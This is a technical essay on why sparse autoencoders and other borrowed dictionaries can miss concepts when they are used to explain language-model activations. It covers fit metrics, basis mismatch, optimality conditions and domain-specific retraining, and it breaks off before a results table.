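# What a borrowed dictionary or concept set can miss when it is used to explain a neural network

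## How a model is explained in a fixed vocabulary

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each position in the input that later layers use. Researchers call this list an activation and treat it as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In the language model Qwen3-8B, the activation passed between layers for each token (a word or part of one) has 4,096 numbers.

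A neural network's individual activations explain little on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore translate activations into a vocabulary of entries that people can name, and use the entries that appear to explain the model. They often borrow this vocabulary, which may come from other text, another model, or a list of concepts that somebody drew up in advance. If the network represents a concept that the vocabulary lacks, the explanation can omit it without leaving a visible gap.

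### One activation as a weighted sum

Bricken and colleagues write an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction (a vector of length 1 in activation space), and each f is a weight that depends on x. The fixed set of directions is called the dictionary. A concept is a property of the input or of the model's state that the model may represent and use. Many methods assume that each concept corresponds to one direction, so a dictionary entry with that direction can represent the concept.

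The sum, written x̂, only approximates x. The remainder is e = x − x̂, so x = x̂ + e holds exactly for any dictionary. Even a random dictionary yields weights for every activation, so the existence of a translation is no evidence that the vocabulary suits the model.

The usual way to learn a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two parts. The encoder computes the weights and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

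z = σ(Ux + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

The columns of the matrix D are the directions. In the simplest version, the function σ is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so no weight is negative. Each learned entry, with its direction and weight, is called a latent. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) chose this word in *Gemma Scope* to distinguish the learned entries from the features that a model supposedly contains, since the two may not match.

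Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over a very large number of activations while holding most weights at zero. Dictionaries usually have far more directions than the space has dimensions, because many researchers suspect that networks pack more features into a layer than it has neurons. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 directions for a layer of 512 neurons. With so many directions, many different combinations can rebuild the same vector, so sparsity is needed to narrow the choice.

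The early method adds a sparsity penalty to the squared error, giving the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|). A larger λ pushes more weights to zero, but the penalty also shrinks the weights that remain. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) instead use TopK, which keeps the k largest weights, sets the rest to zero and trains on the squared error alone. Lieberum and colleagues use a variant called JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold and directly penalises the number of active latents.

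A newly trained latent has no name, so a person, or more often another language model, reads the texts on which it is most active and writes a short description of what they share. The explanation of an activation is then a list of its active latents with their descriptions, and it doesn't describe the part of the activation that the latents fail to reconstruct.

### How well the sum fits

Work in this literature often reports L0, the average number of latents active on one activation. For a TopK autoencoder, L0 is k.

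The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures the size of the remainder. Lieberum and colleagues divide the mean squared reconstruction error by the error from always predicting the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, 1 means no better than predicting the average, and a badly matched dictionary can give a value above 1. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) gives the formula as Var(x − x̂)/Var(x). The two versions agree if the errors average to zero, but with a borrowed dictionary they may not. Its constant vector b was fitted to other activations, so it can add the same error to every reconstruction, and the variance formula ignores a constant error.

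Public SAEs leave a good deal over. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, tested several on the WikiText-103 corpus.

At layer 6 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the paper found an FVU of 0.23 for an SAE with an L0 of 38. Six SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with L0s of 29 to 35, had FVUs between 0.32 and 0.42.

Variance is not the same as importance, however. A direction can vary a lot and hardly affect the output, or the reverse. Loss recovered addresses this by swapping the reconstruction into the running model and measuring how much worse it predicts the next token:

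loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with reconstruction) / (ablated loss − original loss)

The ablated loss is the model's loss when the activation is removed, and *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) replaces the activation with zeros, as is common. Gao and colleagues warn that zeros do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Their own dictionary of 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, yet with the reconstructions substituted in, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model with 10% of its pretraining compute. Other studies use the average activation instead of zeros, and Shi, Li and colleagues, in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), caution against comparing scores across the two baselines.

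A good score on all of these measures does not test the vocabulary itself. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an infinitely wide dictionary with an entry for every point in the space. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, but it would reveal no structure.

### Four kinds of borrowing

An SAE is trained on one layer of one model, using one body of text. A borrowed dictionary is any dictionary, concept set or embedding space that was not fitted to the model and inputs being studied.

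The mildest form of borrowing is to use a dictionary on the model it was trained for, but with different text. Lieberum and colleagues trained nearly all of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, on text like that used to pretrain the first Gemma. Anyone who applies one of these SAEs to medical notes or chat transcripts is using a dictionary fitted to a different kind of text.

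A researcher can also take the dictionary of another model, usually a close relative. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the Qwen team, covers seven models, and for six of them the SAEs come from the base model, before the further training that turns it into an assistant. Some developers adapt the borrowed dictionary. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) took the base-model SAEs and trained them further on conversations to produce SAEs for the chat models. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes the same procedure for GPT-4o.

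Swapping dictionaries is harder between unrelated models because two networks can represent the same features along different directions. Qwen3-1.7B and the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B both have activations of 2,048 numbers, so a dictionary from one would have the right dimensions for the other, but the swap would still require a map between the two spaces first.

Human concept sets start with named concepts, which experts or, more recently, language models choose before training. An SAE's concepts instead emerge from training, a contrast Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) draw in *Position*. Researchers can then use labelled examples to give each named concept a direction, such as the average activation when the concept is present minus the overall average. The meaning of such a direction is fairly secure, but the set includes only the concepts its makers chose.

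The remaining option is the embedding space of another network, often one trained on captioned images, where any phrase has a vector. A map converts the model's activations into vectors in that space, and the nearest phrases serve as the explanation. The vocabulary is enormous, but it can only express distinctions that the second network represents and the map preserves.

### Why researchers borrow

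The most obvious reason to borrow a dictionary is that training one can take a great deal of compute and storage. Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. Its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of data and over a trillion trained parameters. Lieberum and colleagues released the Gemma Scope SAEs because these demands limit research outside industry.

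A public collection is easy to use. The download page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* has the few lines of code needed to load an SAE, and users can search written explanations of latents on Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-27b* page. Ready-made labels save a lot of work because the first Gemma Scope alone has more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap.

A shared dictionary also provides a common basis for comparing models and datasets. McDougall and colleagues note that their chat-model SAEs can be compared directly with the base-model SAEs they started from. Raw activations are a poor substitute. Shi and colleagues review a result in which standard similarity measures can rate two networks with identical features as less alike than two that share only some of their features. *Qwen-Scope* uses a dictionary to compare benchmarks, treating two as similar if they activate largely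 the same latents. Two benchmarks that differ only in a concept missing from the dictionary would therefore look alike.

### Three ways to miss a concept

A toy example of such a gap uses a three-dimensional space and a dictionary of two directions, e1 = (1, 0, 0) and e2 = (0, 1, 0), with no constant vector. The activation consists of only one concept, at strength 1.

Suppose a concept lies along the unit vector (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the dictionary's two entries, e1 and e2, are unit vectors along the first two axes. The best weights are 0.8 on e1 and 0 on e2, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 0.6). This is 36% of the concept's squared length, and no other weights can reduce it because neither entry has a component along the third axis. A borrowed SAE can leave even more unexplained, because its encoder's thresholds are borrowed along with its directions. If the threshold for e1 is 0.9, the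 latent doesn't activate at 0.8, and the whole concept ends up in the remainder.

Now suppose the concept lies along (1, 1, 0)/√2. A reconstruction with one active entry leaves out half of the squared length, and using two makes it exact. But no single entry stands for the concept, so the explanation lists e1 and e2 under their own labels, and a reader has to guess that together they represent one concept.

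Neurons used as a dictionary rebuild every activation perfectly, because an activation is the list of their values, but they can still hide a feature. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The latent's direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and Bricken and colleagues write that the feature would be "effectively invisible" in terms of individual neurons.

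In the third case, a broader entry covers the concept, so the explanation doesn't distinguish it from related concepts. Suppose that e1 has the label "text not in English", and that the model represents Arabic along (0.96, 0, 0.28) and Korean along (0.96, 0, −0.28). Both receive a weight of 0.96 on e1, which leaves about 8% of their squared length unexplained. The two explanations are identical and the label is correct for both, but the difference between Arabic and Korean is entirely in the unexplained part. Bricken and colleagues also found something similar. The neuron that best tracks their Arabic latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. Learned dictionaries can have a version of this problem too, for example when a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers.

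FVU is a poor way to detect any of these problems. It is zero for the concept split across two entries and small for the one under a broad label. Even a 36% loss adds less than 0.0005 to the overall FVU if the concept occurs on 0.13% of tokens, as Arabic script does above, and those activations are of ordinary size.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to find a labelled concept directly in the activations, can help check whether a dictionary has missed something. Shi and colleagues review a study of a chess-playing model in which linear probes reached a coverage score of 0.98 on properties of the board and the best dictionaries reached 0.48, so the dictionaries recovered much less of the information in the activations. The probes did less well on 6 of 15 strategy concepts, and the dictionaries did worst on those same concepts, so some of that shortfall may come from the model. A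 successful probe also does not show that the model learned the concept in training or uses it. Even on a randomly initialised network, probes scored 0.89 for castling rights, which correlate with the move number.

A probe needs labels, so someone must already suspect that the model represents the concept. A concept that does not appear in an explanation may be absent from the model, or just missing from the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues say that measuring how much sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss, and how much this matters in practice, is an open problem.

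## Mathematical results on dictionaries that do not fit the activations

A dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions can usually rebuild any vector exactly, as long as the weights are free. If the columns of D span the space, the weights

z = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹x

give Dz = x for every activation x. Xenaki and Gerstoft (2015), in *Grid-free compressive beamforming*, describe this as the traditional way to locate sound sources with a few sensors. They note that the solution isn't sparse, because it minimises the sum of the squared weights. A dictionary that fits the activations badly can therefore still rebuild them, but the description is no longer short. A vector that one suitable entry could describe may need dozens of unsuitable ones, and an SAE that activates 30 or 40 latents at a time has no room for them. The missing terms end up in the remainder.

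### A tone between two grid frequencies

Engineers know this problem as basis mismatch, and the standard example uses the Fourier dictionary, whose entries are pure tones at fixed frequencies. For a signal of N samples, the frequencies are 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on, in cycles per sample. A tone at exactly one of these frequencies needs one entry. For any other tone, in a long signal, an entry whose frequency is δ grid steps away receives a share of the energy equal to

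(sin πδ / πδ)²

A tone halfway between two grid frequencies has δ = 0.5 for its two nearest entries, so each holds 4/π², or about 41%, of the energy. The next two hold 4.5% each, and the rest is spread thinly over the whole grid. The ten nearest entries hold 96% of the energy, and about 40 are needed to reach 99%. All N entries together still reconstruct the signal exactly. *Windowed Compressed Spectrum Sensing with Block sparsity* (2024) explains that the spread grows with the distance to the nearest grid frequency, so the halfway point is the worst case.

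The spread matters most in compressed sensing, which recovers a signal from fewer measurements than it has dimensions. If the signal is sparse, the method needs far fewer measurements than classical theory would suggest, as Chi, Scharf and colleagues (2011) explain in *Sensitivity to Basis Mismatch in Compressed Sensing*. But an earlier conference paper with the same title (Chi, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2010) argues that no physical field is really sparse in the Fourier dictionary, or in any other dictionary chosen in advance. Even a slightly wrong assumption about the length of the recording can make the signal no longer sparse in the dictionary. Lexa, Davies and Thompson (2011), in *Reconciling Compressive Sampling Systems for Spectrally-sparse Continuous-time Signals*, point out that a signal may be sparse in tones matched to a window of length T but not in tones matched to a slightly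 longer window.

A finer grid reduces the errors from basis mismatch but makes neighbouring entries more alike, which makes sparse recovery harder, as Nichols, Oh and Willett (2014) explain in *Reducing Basis Mismatch in Harmonic Signal Recovery via Alternating Convex Search*. In their simulations, recovery on the finer grid typically returned many frequencies near each true one. The reconstruction error was low, but the description was much longer than necessary. A very large SAE could fail in the same way, with several near-duplicate latents sharing one concept.

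Nichols and colleagues get better descriptions by adjusting the frequencies to fit the data. *Compressed Sensing off the Grid* (2012) drops the grid and lets each frequency take any value, provided that the frequencies in a signal of n samples are at least roughly 4/n apart. Both methods depend on knowing that every component is a sinusoid, whose shape depends only on its frequency. Nobody has a comparable formula for the directions in a language model, where a mismatched entry can be wrong in thousands of coordinates. The Fourier case proves that a small misfit can turn a one-term description into a long one, but it does not estimate how large the misfit is for a borrowed SAE.

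### Measuring how far the active directions have moved

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, propose such a measure for a dictionary applied to new text. They start from the second-moment matrix of the activations,

M = E[xxᵀ]

where E is the average over inputs. For any unit vector u, the number uᵀMu is the average squared size of the activations along u, or their energy in that direction. The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular directions that can be ranked by energy, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the energies. The span of the top r eigenvectors is the active subspace. Lim and colleagues also extract an r-dimensional subspace from the dictionary, using the directions along which its entries are most concentrated (the top left singular vectors of D).

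Each subspace has a projector, a matrix P that maps any vector to the nearest point in the subspace. The faithfulness gap is the distance between the projectors for the new activations and for the dictionary:

Δ = ‖P_new − P_dict‖

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 if the subspaces coincide and √(2r) if they are perpendicular.

Their first proposition bounds the gap for a dictionary whose subspace matches the active subspace of its training activations:

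Δ ≤ (2/γ_train) ‖M_new − M_train‖

Here γ_train is the difference between eigenvalues r and r + 1 of M_train. So a small change in the second moments can cause a large gap only if those two eigenvalues are close together.

The second proposition relates the gap to the energy that a projection loses, L(P) = E‖x − Px‖². No r-dimensional subspace loses less than the active subspace of the new activations, and the excess loss of the dictionary's subspace satisfies

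(γ_new/2) Δ² ≤ L(P_dict) − L(P_new) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) Δ²

with the eigenvalues taken from M_new. Any gap therefore has a cost, which grows with the square of the gap.

This can be checked by hand in two dimensions. Suppose the new activations have eigenvalues 9 and 1, r = 1, and the dictionary's main direction is 30 degrees from the direction with energy 9. The best single direction loses energy 1. The dictionary's direction loses 9 sin²30° + 1 cos²30° = 2.25 + 0.75 = 3, so the excess loss is 2. The squared gap is 2 sin²30° = 0.5, and both bounds equal (9 − 1)/2 × 0.5 = 2. The bounds coincide because there is only one difference between two eigenvalues.

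The first proposition gives a looser bound. If the training activations had the same eigenvalues and their top direction matched the dictionary's, ‖M_new − M_train‖ would be 8 × √0.5, or about 5.66. The bound on the gap would then be 1.41, twice the actual 0.71.

The argument is limited because a dictionary with no excess loss can still miss a concept that affects the model's answer. In three dimensions, suppose the eigenvalues are 9, 1 and 0.01, r = 2, and the dictionary's subspace matches the first two directions exactly. The gap and the excess loss are both zero, but a concept along the third direction lies wholly outside the subspace. That direction has only 0.1% of the energy, and a rare concept's share can be just as small, but the model's answer may still depend on it. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that, in the small network they use as a test case, the directions that matter for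 the output need not be those with the most energy.

The gap only compares where the directions concentrate with where the energy is, so it also doesn't measure what the whole dictionary can express. The dictionaries have 32 directions per dimension, so they would normally span the entire space, and projecting onto all of the directions would lose nothing.

### The repair and its results

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE) changes a dictionary's directions in two steps. The first rotates the dictionary's top r directions onto the active subspace of the new activations, choosing the rotation that moves the entries least. The second refits the entries by regression to reconstruct the new activations from the existing latent activations, with penalties for leaving the subspace or moving far from the rotated dictionary. Both steps have exact formulas. With about 2,000 unlabelled activations,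 GAE took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, compared with about 39 minutes and 4 hours to retrain on 100 million tokens.

GAE leaves the encoder unchanged, so every input activates the same latents at the same strengths. An explanation that lists active latents therefore stays the same, and a concept that had no latent still has none. The repair can improve only the match between each latent and its direction.

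Lim and colleagues tested GAE on SAEs and on transcoders, which are similar networks that predict the output of a model's feed-forward block from its input. They trained the dictionaries on general text and then applied them to web text from after the model's training cutoff, to financial filings, and to prompts designed to provoke hallucinations. For GPT-2 Small with r = 64, where the largest possible gap is 11.31, they measured these gaps:

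| Dictionary | Training text | Later web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| SAE | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |

The transcoder fits the theory quite well, with a moderate gap on its training text and a much larger one on the filings and prompts. The SAE doesn't fit well because its gap is already close to the maximum on its training text. The first proposition assumes a good match at the start, so it explains little of the SAE's gap. A random 64-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a gap of about 10.8. On the filings and prompts, the SAE's main directions are therefore no closer to the active subspace than random ones.

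Lim and colleagues tested whether the repair improves explanations by removing the 32 most important latents from the reconstruction and measuring how far the model's score for the target token fell. They divided this fall by the difference between the scores with all latents and with none, and called the result nComp. A higher nComp means that the top latents matter more to the output. It can exceed 1 if the remaining latents lower the target token's score.

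For the GPT-2 transcoder on the hallucination prompts, GAE raised nComp from 0.74 to 0.96. The best method that needed training, which fitted a second dictionary to what the first failed to reconstruct, reached 0.92. Replacing activations with reconstructions changed the model's loss by 0.047 without GAE and by 0.001 with it. For the Pythia transcoder on financial filings, GAE nearly doubled nComp, from 0.83 to 1.65. For a public SAE with 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B, it raised nComp only from 0.789 to 0.794.

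The separate steps show how loosely the gap relates to this score. For the GPT-2 transcoder on the hallucination prompts, with r = 32, the results were:

| Repair | Faithfulness gap | nComp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 |

The rotation removed the gap completely but made the score much worse, probably in part because the latents still activated as before while their directions had moved. The rotation also discards everything outside the top r directions, which here means 736 of the 768 dimensions. It did better when it discarded less. Lim and colleagues used the rotation alone with r = 512 for the GPT-2 SAEs, and nComp on the same prompts rose from 1.13 to 1.30. A small gap therefore does not guarantee a good score, and the results from the refit alone suggest that the score can improve without one.

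Two details make it harder to attribute the gains to repairing a misfit. Lim and colleagues chose the rank and penalties separately for each kind of text, partly by checking nComp on held-out prompts from the same source. GAE also improved the scores on unseen text from the training corpora, where there should be little misfit to repair. On that text, nComp for the GPT-2 transcoder rose from 1.01 to 1.11, compared with 1.02 to 1.49 on later web text. Lim and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to differences between their sample and the full corpus, but some of it may come from refitting the directions on any data.

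Changing the directions could also make the existing labels wrong. Lim and colleagues checked latents related to nationalities, first names and professions, and found that 93% to 96% of their effects on the relevant tokens kept their sign. This supports keeping the labels for those three groups, which are a very small part of the dictionary's 24,576 entries.

### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

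A dictionary can omit concepts even if it fits its activations as well as its size and training objective allow. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must satisfy, without assuming anything about how the activations arose. The objective is the squared error plus the early sparsity penalty on the weights, with 2λ in place of λ. At an optimum, no small change to the weights and directions lowers this sum.

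One condition concerns pairs of latents. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the directions of latents A and B. If both are inactive on at least one token, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

1 − c ≤ (largest activation of B while A is inactive) / (average activation of B)

where the average includes the tokens on which B is inactive. Perpendicular directions have c = 0, so B must at some point reach its average strength without A. Most pairs of unrelated concepts pass easily.

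In a strict hierarchy, where A stands for "dog" and B for "labrador", for example, B is never active without A. The right-hand side is then zero, so the condition can't hold unless the two directions are identical. This happens because the penalty on the weights favors a smaller total. If a labrador activates both latents at strength 1 along perpendicular directions, the weights add up to 2, but a single latent along the diagonal rebuilds the same vector with a weight of √2, or about 1.41.

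An optimal dictionary therefore avoids having the "dog" and "labrador" latents both active on labradors. The "dog" latent can be inactive on them (feature absorption), or a separate latent for each breed can replace it (feature splitting). Either way, the dictionary may have no latent that covers every case of a general concept the network represents. Dorrell concludes that feature splitting is not evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

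A second condition determines which features can stay in the remainder. Consider a missing feature with direction u that has strength a on a fraction p of the tokens and is otherwise absent. If it is sometimes present and sometimes absent while a latent with direction w is inactive, Dorrell's condition for that latent becomes

−λ/(ap) ≤ cos(w, u) ≤ λ/(a(1 − p))

For a rare feature, the lower limit is usually below −1, so it has no effect, and the upper limit is about λ/a. In the GPT-2 SAE that Dorrell tests, λ is typically about 2.3. A rare feature of strength 10 can then stay in the remainder if its cosine with every latent's direction is at most about 0.23, which means an angle of at least about 77 degrees. One weaker than λ can stay there whatever its direction. Heavier penalties on the weights allow stronger features to stay in the remainder.

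Hierarchies are again the exception. If the missing "labrador" feature appears only when the "dog" latent is active, an optimal "dog" latent must include part of the labrador direction, even if the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular. An explanation would then mention only a dog, although the latent's direction is partly that of a labrador.

These conditions assume that the number of active latents is fixed. Dorrell also shows that an extra latent can lower the total whenever the remainder of some activation is longer than λ. A strong feature can therefore be left in the remainder simply because the dictionary is too small.

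### Testing a dictionary on data it was not trained on

The conditions can also serve as a test, because a dictionary that is optimal for one set of activations may violate them on another. Dorrell applied the pair condition to an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with the OpenWebText corpus. In a sample of 65,024 tokens from that corpus, about 3,700 latents were each active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. There were also no violations among the 77 million pairs tested when rarer latents were included.

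Dorrell then applied the same SAE to other layers of the model, using the same text:

| Layer | FVU | Pairs that break the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

Failed pairs are good evidence that the SAE does not fit the activations, but a poor fit can produce few failures or none. No pair failed at layer 7, although the unexplained variance was twice as high as at layer 8. Only three pairs failed at layer 10, where the SAE did worse than predicting the average activation. Pairs pass easily because the test uses the largest activation, so a single token on which B is active without A can be enough.

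Tests on different text at layer 8 gave a similar pattern, with violations on French and German Wikipedia and computer code but none on English Wikipedia. One latent involved responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it is active so widely that a latent for "as" and "like" is never active without it. On OpenWebText, most of the grammar latents in such pairs are almost always active without the foreign-word latent, in one case 2,115 times out of 2,129.

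In Python code, a latent for stray spaces is active on indentation, and a latent that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary text is active on nested indentation. A reader relying on the original labels would conclude that the model was representing beaches. The dictionary has no suitable entry for indentation depth, and the explanation contains an unrelated label instead of a gap.

The condition on the remainder detects less. Dorrell calculated the smallest λ at which the remainder would be acceptable and divided it by the λ used in training, so a ratio above 1 violates the condition. For SAEs of several sizes, the ratios were 0.19 to 0.35 on OpenWebText and on English, French and German Wikipedia, and 1.0 to 1.9 on code. On code, the main SAE failed narrowly, with four latents over the limit by 1% to 5%, while an SAE with 768 latents failed clearly.

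The SAE passed this test on French and German, although the remainders contained much larger patterns than on OpenWebText. It passed because none of the patterns lined up with a latent in a way that broke the condition. It passed even at layer 4, where the ratio was 0.78 and the SAE left 77% of the variance unexplained.

Dorrell describes the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. The theory also leaves out the encoder, whose design affects which concepts an SAE can find. A violation on new text shows that retraining could lower the sum of error and penalty on that text, but not whether the problem is in the encoder or the directions, or how many concepts are missing.

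## Experiments that change the text a dictionary is trained on

Dorrell's tests can show that a dictionary no longer fits when the text changes, but they don't reveal what a dictionary trained on the new text would contain. To find out, researchers train several SAEs on activations from the same model, using different text for each, and compare what the SAEs can express.

### The refusal direction in two dictionaries

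In 2024, researchers ran such an experiment on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, an assistant model with half a billion parameters. They trained two SAEs on activations from a middle layer, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training data. One used text from the Pile, a large corpus of web pages and other writing, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. They put both datasets in the model's chat format and kept all other settings identical.

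The researchers then tested each SAE on both kinds of text. Explained variance is 1 minus the FVU:

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |

The SAE trained on the wrong text explains 6 or 7 percentage points less variance and uses more latents. By these measures, the Pile SAE still looks usable on conversations.

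The Pile SAE did much worse on one concept, the refusal of harmful requests. Earlier work had linked this behaviour in chat models to a single direction. The researchers computed that direction by averaging the activations at the end of 64 harmful instructions and subtracting the average for 64 harmless ones. For each SAE, they ranked the latents by how much their average activation differed between the two groups. They then used linear regression to combine the top latents' directions into the best approximation of the refusal direction. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than the chat SAE did with one.

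The labels also differed. The chat SAE's top latent responds to the formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal would begin. The Pile SAE's top latent also responds to formatting tokens, but often at the end of the assistant's reply. Its second responds to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Another Pile latent seems to represent harm in general, because it responds to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" themselves. The Pile dictionary therefore splits refusal across dozens of entries, and the closest sensible label is too broad. Harmful requests are probably much rarer in the Pile than other text about harm, and an SAE of this size has few latents for rare concepts.

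The researchers also trained an SAE on each text using activations from the base model. The SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the Pile SAE trained on the chat model's activations. For this concept, the text mattered more than the version of the model. This fits with *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, which reports good transfer when the training text stays the same. An SAE trained on only the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also beat the Pile SAE, so the amount of text doesn't explain the result.

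The experiment has a clean design but covers only one small model, one type of SAE and one concept, which naturally suits chat text. The researchers trained only one SAE on each combination of text and model, so some of the difference could come from the random starting values. That is less likely because the base-model SAE, which was trained separately, succeeded. The researchers had hoped to train an SAE once and reuse it for any task, but concluded that this now seemed much less likely.

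### Training on a single domain

One remedy is to train a new SAE on text from the domain of interest. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) did this for medicine in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, citing the refusal result as one of their reasons. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Their SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at every L0 and recovered more of the model's loss.

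O'Neill and colleagues also fitted a linear map to predict the reconstruction error from the original activation. If the map predicts the error well, the SAE has probably missed directions that a dictionary could have included. The map predicted less of the error for the medical SAEs than for Gemma Scope, so the medical SAEs seem to have missed fewer such directions.

The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope latents that O'Neill and colleagues list for comparison include ones for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get". The labels in both lists accurately predicted when the latents would be active, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.9, but many of the Gemma Scope labels gave no information about the medical content.

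The size of the improvement is less certain, because the training procedures differed in more than the text. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, and all the examples followed a standard layout. Training used 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens, which left little unseen text for testing. The gain on other medical writing, such as clinical notes, could be smaller.

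Many subjects don't have a ready-made collection of 50 million tokens. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started from a small sample and searched a general corpus for similar passages. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, then continued training a general SAE for Gemma 2B on the retrieved text. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, especially when the test text had a different format from the sample.

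They compared this specialised SAE with one that was trained further on unselected OpenWebText. At the same L0, the specialised SAE preserved more of the model's ability to predict physics text. Its directions also promoted more of the rare physics words as next tokens, which suggests that it had entries for more of the rare concepts.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried a different training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so errors on rare concepts count for little. Their tilted loss gives the largest errors more weight:

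tilted loss = (1/t) log[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

Here L₁ to L_N are the losses on N examples. When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the average loss, and when t is very large, it approaches the largest loss. For two examples with losses of 1 and 5, the average is 3, but the tilted loss is 4.3 at t = 1 and 4.9 at t = 10. Training with a large t covered more rare words and gave labels that better predicted when latents would be active. The latents also became broader, so they were less suited to precise changes to the model.

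A test on short biographies shows when this specialisation matters. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then removed latents related to gender and tested the classifier on all four combinations of gender and profession. These are its accuracies on the group where it did worst:

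| SAEs used | After removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of their latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth of their latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Retraining the classifier removed nearly all of the specialised SAEs' advantage when the dictionaries were full, but not when most of the latents were gone. Further training on relevant text therefore helped most when the dictionary actually lacked entries.

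The method depends on the sample that starts the search. As with a linear probe, someone has to suspect that a concept exists and find examples of it. A poor sample can leave the concept out of the retrieved text, and therefore out of the dictionary.

### A second dictionary for the errors

Further training can also improve the fit without adding new concepts. *Domain specific SAEs* compares three ways to adapt a general SAE for Gemma 2B to school and college textbooks. The first trains the general SAE further, the second trains a small new SAE on the textbooks alone, and the third trains a small SAE to reconstruct the general SAE's errors. The first two preserved slightly more of the model's performance. But further training hardly changed the encoder, so the latents were active on the same passages as before and would have received the same labels.

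The error-trained SAE learned latents that were rarer in web text and less similar to existing ones. In a blind rating of latents from mathematics and biology textbooks, its latents were also more specific to the subject than those of the SAE trained on textbooks alone. The raters marked 22 of its latents as especially good, compared with 7 from the other SAE, but there were only two raters and the comparison used one model. Further training had a larger effect in the biography test by Muhamed and colleagues, where it raised the number of active latents from 602 to 908.

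Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, applied the error-training method to larger models. They leave the first SAE unchanged and train a second one to predict its error from the same activation. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The second SAE has 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, and trains on a billion tokens from one domain. The first SAEs explained 71.9% of the variance on general web text for Qwen 2.5 7B and 67.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. The results for three specialised kinds of text were:

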